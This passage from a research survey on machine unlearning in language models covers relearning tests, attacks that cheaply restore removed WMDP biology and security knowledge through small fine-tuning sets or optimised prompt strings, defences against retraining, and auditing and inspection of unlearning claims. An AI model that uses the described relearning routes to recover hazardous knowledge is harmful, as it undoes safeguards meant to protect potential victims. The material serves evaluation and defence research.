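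A model that never had the content will also improve with training, so it is the right control. Deeb and Roger ran this control on invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In the example above, if the control model rose from 30 to 34 per cent, training alone would explain only 4 of the 44 recovered points. If it rose to 70 per cent, training would explain 40 of them, and the test would provide very little evidence about the removal.

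With this control, a tester can also train on the removed content itself, because both models then receive the same answers. The tester compares how much training the unlearned model and the model that never had the content need to reach a given score. If the unlearned model needs 10,000 words of text and the other needs 100,000, whatever remained in the weights reduced the training needed by nine-tenths. After a complete removal, both models should need about the same amount.

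*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned with its method regained the removed answers more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a retrained model learned them.

A model can give nearly the same answers as a retrained model and still relearn the removed content faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a second one, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two nearly agreed. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same with arithmetic, using an oracle that had not been trained on multiplication or division. A model can therefore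 come close to retrain equivalence, as Yu and colleagues define it, and still keep most of the content that was meant to be removed.

Someone with a model of unknown history usually has no such control and must approximate it. The easiest way is to test the same model on content that is new to it. If the removed facts are the dates of historical events, the tester can collect comparable events from after the model's release, train the model on T, and then test it on both V and the recent events. Training on T gives the model practice with the format, which helps with both groups, but only V can benefit from information left in the weights. The two groups must be equally hard to guess, so the wrong options for the recent events should also be recent years.

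A tester can also use either of the substitutes described earlier for comparing answers, which are an older model and a pair of small models trained with and without the content. But size and training data affect how fast a model learns, and the order of training may too, since it affects how fast a model unlearns.

### Tests that supply the missing information

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests teach the model the information they are meant to recover. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written and its original training could not have included those authors. GPT-4 wrote the authors' details, so the right answers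 may share features that a model can learn to recognize. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have reported that the removal had failed.

Prompts can also carry information. One attack on WMDP's biology questions searches for a string of 100 tokens to place before every question. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, and that encoding the right answers to 55 per cent of the questions would take about 1,430. The string therefore has enough room for the answers, but their experiment is better evidence that it can contain them. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a string. Placing this string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

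Format also affects the results. After relearning, unlearned models nearly regained their original accuracy when the tester compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but showed no such recovery, particularly with NPO, when the tester compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Models also relearned from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the data used for unlearning.

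Feng and colleagues propose that a test should put as little new information into the model as possible and cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended answers. They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget" for each test, which limits the information the attacker may add, and report leakage in several formats.

The split design satisfies the first principle as long as T and V are independent. The Phi-1.5 result shows that different names are not enough to make them independent, so the control is needed even with a split. The second principle must be addressed separately. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts written as plain text and tested them as multiple-choice questions, so their results do not depend on matching formats. But they did not test whether the models could write out the recovered facts without a list of options.

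### What comes back after the usual methods

Much of the evidence on relearning concerns RMU and WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). WMDP uses questions as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge, and nearly 1,300 of them are about biology. Some WMDP questions depend on the same piece of information or test a skill, so Deeb and Roger made a filtered version for their split.

RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the model's internal activations. Let $h(t)$ be the activation at a chosen layer for token $t$, $h_0(t)$ its value in the original model, and $u$ a fixed random direction. RMU lowers

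$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive settings. The first term pushes every activation for forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for other text where they were. General public text can serve as $D_r$, so RMU does not require the original training data.

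Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. They kept the versions that lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained questions. On three sets of facts from pretraining, including the filtered WMDP and the years of twentieth-century events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a rate of 88 per cent would put the unlearned model at 57 per cent after further training, with about four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing. Further training restored the years even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25 per cent.

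The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35 per cent. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, that is about the accuracy of the model that had never seen the birthdays, so these two methods may have removed most of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that success on TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, may not carry over to facts from pretraining.

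They also checked that their test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model a set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98 to 35 per cent, and training on T quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

New information in the training data cannot explain all such results. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent, and training on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4 per cent. Those five harmless examples could hardly have contained the answers to hundreds of questions.

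Later tests found similar weaknesses. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model that had unlearned the WMDP biology material with NPO answered 26 per cent of the questions correctly before relearning and 63 per cent after relearning from 60 examples. With an added step designed to make relearning harder, it answered 36 per cent correctly after relearning from the same number of examples.

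Low recovery can mean that the model is too damaged to relearn anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points on the WMDP biology and security questions, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A tester can check for this kind of damage by also teaching the model something harmless, as *Not All Change Is Damage* does with a news-classification task. If the model is slow to learn that too, its slowness on the removed content shows damage rather than removal.

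### Making a finished model harder to retrain

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the cheap recovery. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many inputs share, which they call dominant components, and much less along a long tail of minor components. They found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses over 90 per cent of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$ as roughly

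$$1-e^{-a\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $a$ is a constant. If relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change along one component, it reverses only about 3 per cent along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the minor ones instead. They tested it with the split design on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for WMDP's computer-security questions, where the original model scored 57.6 per cent. MLP Breaking unlearns by making some layers' outputs unlike their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, filters dominant components out of the gradient. The share recovered uses the formula from the invented example.

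| Method | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Accuracy after relearning (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94 |
| MLP Breaking with minor components | 26.0 | 52.0 | 82 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18 |

The combination in the last row resists relearning far better than RMU, and it lowered the score on a general-knowledge exam only from 65.1 to 64.7. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, which accounts for about 19 of the 24 points between the second row and the last. The share recovered also exaggerates what minor components add to CIR. They lowered accuracy after relearning by 5.6 points but raised accuracy before it by 5.7, and both changes narrow the gap between the two. Accuracy after relearning is therefore the safer figure for comparing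 methods. Here it is 31.6 per cent, close to guessing, but we do not know how a model that never had the content would score after the same training.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slow relearning the objective. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up, over all the steps, how far its error exceeds the lowest error it can reach. Their method combines training on retained data with gradient ascent, random noise in the weights, or both. On image classifiers, it produced long delays while keeping accuracy close to that of retrained models.

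The sum depends on both the speed of relearning and the initial error. If the excess error halves at every step, a model that starts with an excess of 1 accumulates a total of 2, and a model that starts at 4 accumulates 8, although both relearn at the same rate. Gradient ascent can therefore raise the score just by raising the initial error. Tran and Woo also treat a longer delay as always better, whereas the target should be the finite delay of a model that never had the images. In image generators, the method shortened the delay instead of lengthening it. Adding both the ascent and the noise to an existing way of removing sexual content reduced the delay from 538 to 517, and adding them to a second existing method reduced it from 530 to 507.

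Lee and colleagues get closer to the control by moving the model's behaviour into new weights. They first suppress the unwanted ability by ordinary unlearning. They then distil this "teacher" model by training a "student" model, which starts with random weights, to reproduce its output probabilities. The student learns the teacher's behaviour without acquiring abilities that unlearning had only suppressed. In some of their tests on Korean and arithmetic, the student relearned the removed abilities almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

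Training a student from random weights takes a great deal of computation. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher,

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

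UNDO can also start from a finished model. Lee and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2-2B, a published model with about 2 billion weights, and found that it slowed relearning of the WMDP material. But general-knowledge accuracy fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and accuracy. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data. Someone who has only the weights can collect unlabelled public text for distillation, but may not have enough computing power to repair the model fully.

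### Keeping the content out during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can try to keep the model from ever learning the content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering whole documents removes useful text along with the medical passages, so they used a classifier to mark individual tokens. In one version they excluded the marked tokens from the loss, and in another they also replaced them with a placeholder. With replacement, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

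They compared this with RMU by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the model unlearned with RMU needed 13 times fewer fine-tuning tokens than the model trained with token replacement, and 1.5 times fewer than the one trained on filtered documents. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of the training tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training kept repairing the damage, and general performance suffered little.

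Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 113 million weights, the suppressed models needed 3.05 times as many tokens as models that were only filtered. The ratio rose to 4.07 at 224 million weights, 13.53 at 521 million and 20.36 at 1.03 billion. When they applied RMU to the filtered models instead, the ratio stayed between 1.34 and 1.47. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who appear to have applied RMU to models that had learned medicine in full. RMU adds a little resistance to a filtered model but doesn't make an unfiltered model as resistant as a filtered one.

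Although the ratios are large, every model reached the target with little text. The most resistant one needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its pretraining. The advantage also depends on the measure, since by the end of a longer attack the two largest suppressed models did no worse on medical questions than models trained with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi note that they have not shown that the trend holds for larger models or for truly hazardous subjects.

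Neither pretraining method helps someone with a finished model, because both require the full training data and a new training run.

| Method | Usable on a finished model of unknown history? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Yes, but the content returns cheaply | Weights, forget set, general text |
| Minor components, Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Weights, forget set, harmless text on related subjects |
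| Longer relearning delay, Tran and Woo | Only with retained data, and tested only on image models | Weights, forget set, retained data |
| Distillation after unlearning, Lee and colleagues | Yes, with enough computing power | Weights, forget set, a large amount of unlabelled text |
| Token filtering, Rathi and Radford | No | Control of pretraining, a classifier for tokens |
| Suppression during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi | No | Control of pretraining, a classifier for documents |

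### Removal or a harder route back

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if changing the fact would not predictably change the model's weights after unlearning. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that learned the date and then completely unlearned it should end up with no predictable difference in its weights. Formally, the weights after unlearning and the answer have zero mutual information. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

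A relearning test can show that a removal fails this definition, but not that the removal meets it. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T would uncover only T, and V would seem to be gone. A method can also obstruct the training itself. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations for harmful text. Many training settings recovered little, but a wider search found some that gave the same accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

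If a model resists relearning more than a model that never had the content, something besides the content's absence must contribute to that resistance. This may account for part of DETER's twentyfold figure. Some of the figure could also reflect a real lack of medical knowledge, because the filtered models used for comparison had probably learned some medicine from documents that the filter missed. A high loss before relearning does not show that the content was removed. In one variant of DETER, the suppressed model was initially far worse at medical text, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

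In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey methods based on gradients, on the estimated influence of examples, and on targeted edits. They conclude that none achieves true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, and they argue that hazardous knowledge requires this standard. But matching a retrained model may not protect potential victims, as explained earlier. They are protected when it is hard to get help from the model, either because the knowledge is absent or because an obstacle holds up against determined attempts to reach it.

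The kind of data that relearning requires matters as much as the amount. If restoring a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen takes two million tokens of text on the subject, the attacker must already have found that text and could read it or paste it into a question instead. Recovery from a few harmless examples is a more serious failure for a model with public weights, because the attacker doesn't need any dangerous material to begin with.

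## Make the removal open to audit

A person who asks a company to remove their data usually sees only the company's reply that it has done so. An auditor, such as a regulator or an independent expert, can check that reply on the person's behalf. The auditor needs more than the unlearned weights, because training with the removed example and training without it can lead to the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that unlearning should mean running a particular procedure, not ending up with particular weights.

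### Why the weights cannot prove a removal

The examples in a batch affect a gradient step only through the average of their gradients, and different batches can have the same average. For example, 1 and 5 average to 3, and so do 2 and 4. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell whether 5 was one of the numbers. Thudi and colleagues proved that such batches exist when neural networks are trained in the usual way, and they found close matches for standard models and datasets. Training on a dataset that contains a given example can therefore produce the same weights as training on one that doesn't.

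A definition is too weak if it counts a model as unlearned whenever retraining without the example could have produced its weights. The original model may already meet that definition, so a company could leave it unchanged and correctly claim, under the definition, to have unlearned the example. In the simplest case, two people supplied identical records and one asks for removal. A training run that used only the other person's copy could have produced the same weights.

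Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a full record of the training cannot formally prove that a given example was left out. A verifier can take each saved copy of the weights, repeat the recorded step and check that it leads to the next copy. This shows that the recorded steps could have produced the final weights, but not that the company followed them.

They ask instead for a procedure whose properties ensure the removal and for auditable evidence that the owner ran it correctly. Differential privacy is likewise a property of an algorithm, not of any single result. A certified unlearning method has the required properties in theory, but someone still has to check that the owner ran that method.

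Thudi and colleagues assume an owner who wants to avoid the work and holds every intermediate copy of the weights. They allow for small numerical differences between reruns but leave open how large an error a verifier should accept. They also do not restrict the order in which training uses the examples. A verifier who fixed that order in advance, or accepted only very small errors, would leave fewer alternative routes.

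The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition compares the distributions of models that retraining and unlearning produce. The two procedures can produce the same weights on one occasion and still differ in how often they produce them, so the result from Thudi and colleagues does not invalidate methods that use this definition, although they say it invalidates all existing approximate methods. They answer that a suitable way of sampling the data could make even these frequencies match, but that would change the retraining procedure. The definition still makes sense if the standard specifies ordinary retraining with randomly drawn batches. However, someone who has only a single model cannot tell from its weights which procedure produced it.

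If the aim is to prevent disclosure, the training history matters little, because two identical models reveal the same information. But proof that the company never used one person's copy of a record would matter to someone who objected to that use.

Other researchers have tried to make the definition of unlearning easier to check. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces the unknown retrained model with a test of statistical independence on the model's outputs. It proves that a model that passes the test and stays useful also approximately matches a retrained one. An auditor could run such a test without a reference model, but only on the data they have.

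### Proving which procedure the company ran

A procedural audit checks that the company ran the unlearning procedure it described. Four kinds of evidence can support such an audit. A log records each step with its data, settings and intermediate weights. A commitment is a short code computed from a file and published before the work starts. Changing the file later would change the code, so the company cannot quietly substitute another forget set or starting model. Trusted hardware is an isolated part of a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran on which inputs. A cryptographic proof is a short piece of data that lets an auditor verify that a given program turned the committed inputs into the committed result, without seeing the inputs.

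Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, cite one published unlearning protocol that uses trusted hardware and another that combines cryptographic proofs with a chain of commitments. They also warn that a dishonest owner can deceive some verification schemes.

| Evidence | What it establishes about the unlearning step | What the auditor must still trust |
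|---|---|---|
| Log | The recorded steps lead from the starting weights to the final ones, within a small error | That the company took those steps |
| Commitment | The company fixed the starting weights, forget set and settings before the run | That it then used them |
| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran on particular inputs | The chip and its maker |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed program turned the committed inputs into the committed result | The proof system and the software that implements it |

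If nobody recorded the earlier training, all this evidence can show only what the company did to the weights it started with, not what the model had already learned, from which sources or in what order. In the earlier two-point example, a proof that someone took two ascent steps would be equally valid for the AB and BA models, although only the AB model would end close to the retrained prediction on the forgotten point.

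A proof of the unlearning step is most useful when the procedure's guarantee holds from any starting point, as it does for noisy fine-tuning, the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues. An auditor would need evidence of the initial weight shrinking, the gradient limits, the number of steps, and the amount and source of the random noise. They would also have to check that the fine-tuning data did not include the forget set. Searching the committed data for exact copies is easy, but the search could miss a summary or paraphrase. If all these checks passed, the auditor could rely on the certificate without knowing the model's history, but the method would still greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

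For sharded training, the developer should also publish a commitment to the assignment of examples to shards before training starts.

The auditor must also check that the audited weights are the ones customers use, since otherwise the audit may cover a file the company never deploys. To make this possible, the company can run its public service on trusted hardware that signs a hash of the loaded weights. The company should also publish its commitments before the unlearning starts, and keep the weights from before and after, the program, the settings and the random seeds. Most of this takes little effort at the time but would be hard to reconstruct later.

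### What epsilon means for an auditor

A procedural audit does not show how well the procedure works. A statistical audit tests this by measuring how easily unlearned models can be told apart from retrained ones. The number $\varepsilon$ in a certificate is an upper limit on how easily a test can do so.

Let $a$ be the test's false-alarm rate, the chance that it flags a retrained model, and let $q$ be its detection rate, the chance that it flags an unlearned one. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, restate the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition as two inequalities between these error rates. Rearranged, they give

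$$q\le\min\big\{e^{\varepsilon}a+\delta,\;\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-a)\big\}.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and $\delta$ equal to zero, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 caps detection at about 5.5 per cent, and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 caps it at about 13.6 per cent. The cap rises to 37 per cent at 2 and 95 per cent at 3. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a test that flags 50 of 1,000 retrained models would flag at most 136 of 1,000 unlearned ones.

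The cap applies to everything an auditor could do with one model, including reading its weights and asking it any number of questions. A low cap is reassuring for the person whose data the company removed, but it also means that finding nothing in a single model is weak evidence for the auditor. The algorithm may satisfy a small $\varepsilon$, or the test may be poor. Testing can show that $\varepsilon$ is larger than the company claims, but not that it is small.

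### Testing an algorithm over many runs

An auditor who can repeat the whole process gets much stronger evidence. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) presents a program for this. The program computes a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, a value that the true $\varepsilon$ exceeds with 95 per cent confidence.

The program splits a pool of candidate examples into batches and draws half of the batches at random. It trains a model on the retained data and the drawn batches, leaving out the other half, then uses the unlearning algorithm to remove the drawn batches. The program then uses the final model's confidence on each example to guess which batches were drawn, and it may abstain on the hardest ones. After perfect unlearning, about half of its guesses would be right.

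To turn correct guesses into a bound, the program uses the fact that every unlearned model should be close to a model trained on the retained data alone. If $\delta$ is zero and each is within $\varepsilon$ of that reference, any two unlearned models are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. With six batches there are 20 ways to draw three, and the chance of naming the exact draw is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+19}.$$

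This is 5 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 0 and 28 per cent when it is 1. If the program identifies the draw far more than 28 per cent of the time over many runs, $\varepsilon$ is almost certainly above 1.

The table gives the lower bounds for three methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The candidate pool was a tenth of the training data.

| Method | Forget set drawn at random | Forget set from largely separate classes |
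|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning on retained data | 79.5 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data only | 81.5 | 84 |
| Newton step using the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 10 |

The audit showed that the Newton method's certificate does not apply to this network, because its proof requires a convex loss and the network's loss is not convex. Noisy fine-tuning and rewinding to a checkpoint, the two certified methods whose proofs allow a non-convex loss, had very small bounds.

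Bounds for heuristic methods, which have no guarantee, often exceeded 50 or 60 on the photographs. For a method that alternates between steps on the retained data and steps on the forget set, the bound on largely separate classes rose from 0 to 18 to 66 as the forget-set steps became less frequent. In a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, bounds ranged from 0.17 to about 16, and gradient ascent had the lowest.

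A small bound does not confirm a certificate. The measured bound for noisy fine-tuning was about zero even when the claimed $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, a level that would allow almost any difference. This is partly because the test used six batches and 100 runs, and with those numbers the formula cannot give a bound above about 3.2 even if every guess is right. For the heuristic methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 4,500 batches of one photograph each, which allows far larger bounds, so bounds of 0 and 80 are not on the same scale. The program still did no better than guessing against noisy fine-tuning, which counts in that method's favour, but two of the three researchers had helped to develop it. On simple convex problems, the measured bounds came much closer to the claimed values.

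A large bound also needs careful reading, because it covers the whole forget set. It rules out a strong guarantee for the group but does not show that every person in the group is exposed. In the photograph tests, each run removed 2,250 examples. If their traces simply add up, a total of 80 is about 0.036 per example, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could then detect any given example at most 5.2 per cent of the time. The main results also set $\delta$ to zero, while the certificates allow a small positive $\delta$.

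The audit requires repeated training with known starting weights and a known data order. For noisy fine-tuning, the settings imply about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning, most of them to calibrate the guesses. The audit therefore tests an algorithm rather than a particular model whose history is unknown. Someone with such a model could test their chosen algorithm on small models they train themselves, but Yu and colleagues' training-order experiments suggest that the results for a local method may not carry over. The audit is more informative for a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on the original training, because it can expose mistakes in the proof or the code.

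### Audits of a finished model, and why their verdicts differ

Some audits avoid repeatedly training the original model. *TAPE* (2025) uses only the unlearning step. It trains a second network to reconstruct the removed data from the difference between the model's outputs before and after unlearning. This could work for a model with no training records, provided the company kept a copy of the model from before the removal. But a trace that is equally strong before and after unlearning would not appear in the difference.

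Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, also audit unlearning without a retrained model, large numbers of shadow models or changes to the original training. They tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning could remove the data effectively, but methods that deliberately worsen the model's performance on the forget set failed and damaged the model. Methods based on the curvature of the loss also failed, even when they came with a certificate.

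The July auditor also found that a curvature method had failed, but its bounds for fine-tuning were above 80 on photographs, which contradicts the favourable verdict on that method. The results may differ because the auditor adds up faint traces over thousands of examples, which a test of individual examples could miss. The two teams may also have fine-tuned for different lengths of time or at different learning rates.

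Ribero (2026), in the Google Research article *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, points out that two models trained on the same data with different batch sizes can give differently distributed outputs. A test that flags any difference from the reference model will then fail a model that never saw the forget set. The risk is greater when the original settings are unknown, because the auditor cannot tell whether a difference comes from leftover data or a different batch size.

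Ribero and her collaborators instead test whether the model's outputs are closer to a retrained model's or to the original's. Their test correctly passed the retrained models. Of the simplified unlearning methods they tried, only training on random labels passed. Fine-tuning, pruning and a method that weakens selected connections failed.

The comparison still requires a retrained model, so it can't be used when the data are gone. It is also lenient, since a model just over halfway from the original to the retrained one would pass. The random-label method had also done well on the independence test described earlier, although its accuracy on the removed photographs was well above that of retrained models. Since the result can depend on the choice of test, the company and the auditor should agree on the test and the pass mark before the unlearning starts.

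### What querying a model reveals about other people

An audit can also expose people who never asked for a removal. A model's answers depend on everyone whose data it still contains, so an auditor who studies those answers may learn who those people are. Tang and colleagues prove, for a class of simple models, that a behavioural audit that can catch partial unlearning also reveals something about who is in the retained data.

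The audit can be modeled as two games. In the compliance game, the owner computes the full unlearning update and applies either all of it or a part, such as half. The auditor queries the resulting model and judges whether the owner applied the full update. In the curiosity game, the auditor uses the same answers to guess whether a particular person's record is in the retained data. The auditor follows the agreed rules, knows the forget set, and can train practice models on similar data.

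Tang and colleagues connect the games with what they call the bridging inequality. For any question the auditor might ask, finishing a partial removal would change the model's answer by some amount, and so would taking one retained person out of the training data. Under the inequality, the change from taking the person out is at least $\kappa$ times the change from finishing the removal, minus some error terms. $\kappa$ is large when the person's record and the forget set pull the weights along nearly the same line, and when the record has a strong influence compared with the whole forget set. In those cases, a question that exposes an unfinished removal also exposes whether the person was in the training data.

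Over a series of questions, this leads to

$$\beta\ge\min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')-\text{error terms}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the auditor passes a partial removal, and $\alpha'$ is the chance that the auditor fails a complete one. The advantage $\beta$ in the curiosity game runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are both 0.05. Ignoring the error terms, $\beta$ is then at least 0.18, so the auditor can be right about the person 59 per cent of the time instead of 50.

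According to Tang and colleagues, a $\kappa$ of at least 0.2 is realistic for the most exposed person when the forget set is a tenth of the data or less. For most people, $\kappa$ is close to zero. It falls roughly as the inverse square root of the forget set's size, so auditing one person's erasure puts the others at more risk than auditing a large batch of requests.

The proof requires a loss that is convex in the weights and an unlearning method that takes one Newton step. It also assumes that the auditor chooses the questions without reference to the particular person. Some questions may reveal unfinished unlearning without exposing anyone in the retained data, but finding them would require knowing who is in those data. One of the error terms disappears only when the person's record shifts the weights along exactly the same line as the forget set. The result is therefore strongest for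 people whose data resemble the removed data and weak for everyone else.

In tests on a small convex classifier, the most exposed person's leakage was consistently above the proved minimum. Tang and colleagues then trained 128 neural networks on shopping records and 32 on photographs, and unlearned 1,000 records or 500 photographs from each. They used gradient ascent for both kinds of data and also tested a newer method, SalUn, on the shopping records. Ten randomly chosen questions were enough to catch an owner who had done only a tenth of the work. With more questions, the auditor did better at both games. When all the removed photographs came from one class, the auditor learned more about the remaining photographs in that class. These results suggest that the conflict extends beyond convex models but do not prove that it is unavoidable there, and none of the models was a language model.

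Adding noise to the answers makes both games harder for the auditor, but the auditor can make up for it by asking more questions, so the conflict remains. Training the original model with differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about the retained people, but it also makes unfinished unlearning harder to detect. The removal may also weaken that protection. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, found that approximate unlearning can compromise the privacy of both the removed and the retained records, even in models trained this way.

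A cryptographic proof of the unlearning run lets the auditor check it without querying the model. Tang and colleagues recommend combining such a proof with differential privacy in both training and unlearning. They know of no complete protocol that detects dishonest owners, protects the people whose data is retained, and resists deception.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) separates what auditors see from what the public sees. After unlearning, further training widens the gap between forget-set and retained examples on a measure that compares the original model with the unlearned one. A second component hides that gap in answers to the public. Together, the two scored almost perfectly for auditability and leaked little to the public. None of eleven existing methods did well on all four of forgetting, retained performance, resistance to membership inference and auditability.

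The separation protects people whose data were retained from the public, but not from the auditor, who is the curious party in Tang and colleagues' work. The developer also trains the gap into the model deliberately, so the gap is better evidence of that training than of the data having lost their influence.

### How often to inspect

Inspections cost money, and companies respond to the chance of being caught. Lin and colleagues model inspection as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses $\varepsilon$, where a higher value means less thorough unlearning and a more accurate model. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, $m$. If any inspection finds a violation, the company pays a fine $p$ and has to unlearn again to a set standard. The auditor's payoff rises with more thorough unlearning and with money from fines, and falls by the cost $c$ of each inspection.

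In the main version of the model, the inspections catch the company with probability $1-e^{-m\varepsilon}$. An auditor who keeps the number secret cannot influence the company's choice, so for a given $\varepsilon$ the best number is

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{c},$$

or zero if $\varepsilon$ is below $c/p$. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection. The auditor then makes no inspections while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05, about seven when it is 0.14 and three when it is 1. Fewer inspections are enough at the higher value because each is more likely to find something.

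In the game, thorough unlearning damages the model more as deletion requests rise, so the company chooses a higher $\varepsilon$. Surprisingly, if the fine is also high, the auditor can reduce inspections and still catch more violations. In simulations with a fine of 20, inspections started to fall once requests covered 4.5 per cent of the data, but with low fines, inspections kept rising. Lin and colleagues see a parallel in China, whose 2025 rules call for less frequent audits of how companies handle personal data, but those rules could have many other causes.

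The numbers depend on a formula that overstates how often an auditor would detect violations. Lin and colleagues assume that a single inspection at an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects 65 per cent of violations. Their own inequalities cap the detection rate at 13.6 per cent when $\delta$ is zero. The main analysis in effect assumes no false alarms, which lowers that cap to zero.

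Lin and colleagues also treat inspections as independent, though they acknowledge that tests of the same model may make the same errors. The cap covers all inspections of one model together, so repeating them helps only if the auditor accepts more false alarms. If a single failure is enough to fail a model, ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would fail about 40 per cent of perfectly retrained models.

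The game also assumes that the auditor knows how much accuracy the company loses by unlearning and what share of the data the requests cover. The simulations use a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights. Detection becomes easier as $\varepsilon$ grows, so the trend towards fewer inspections may hold under a better formula, but these figures are not a sound basis for an inspection schedule.

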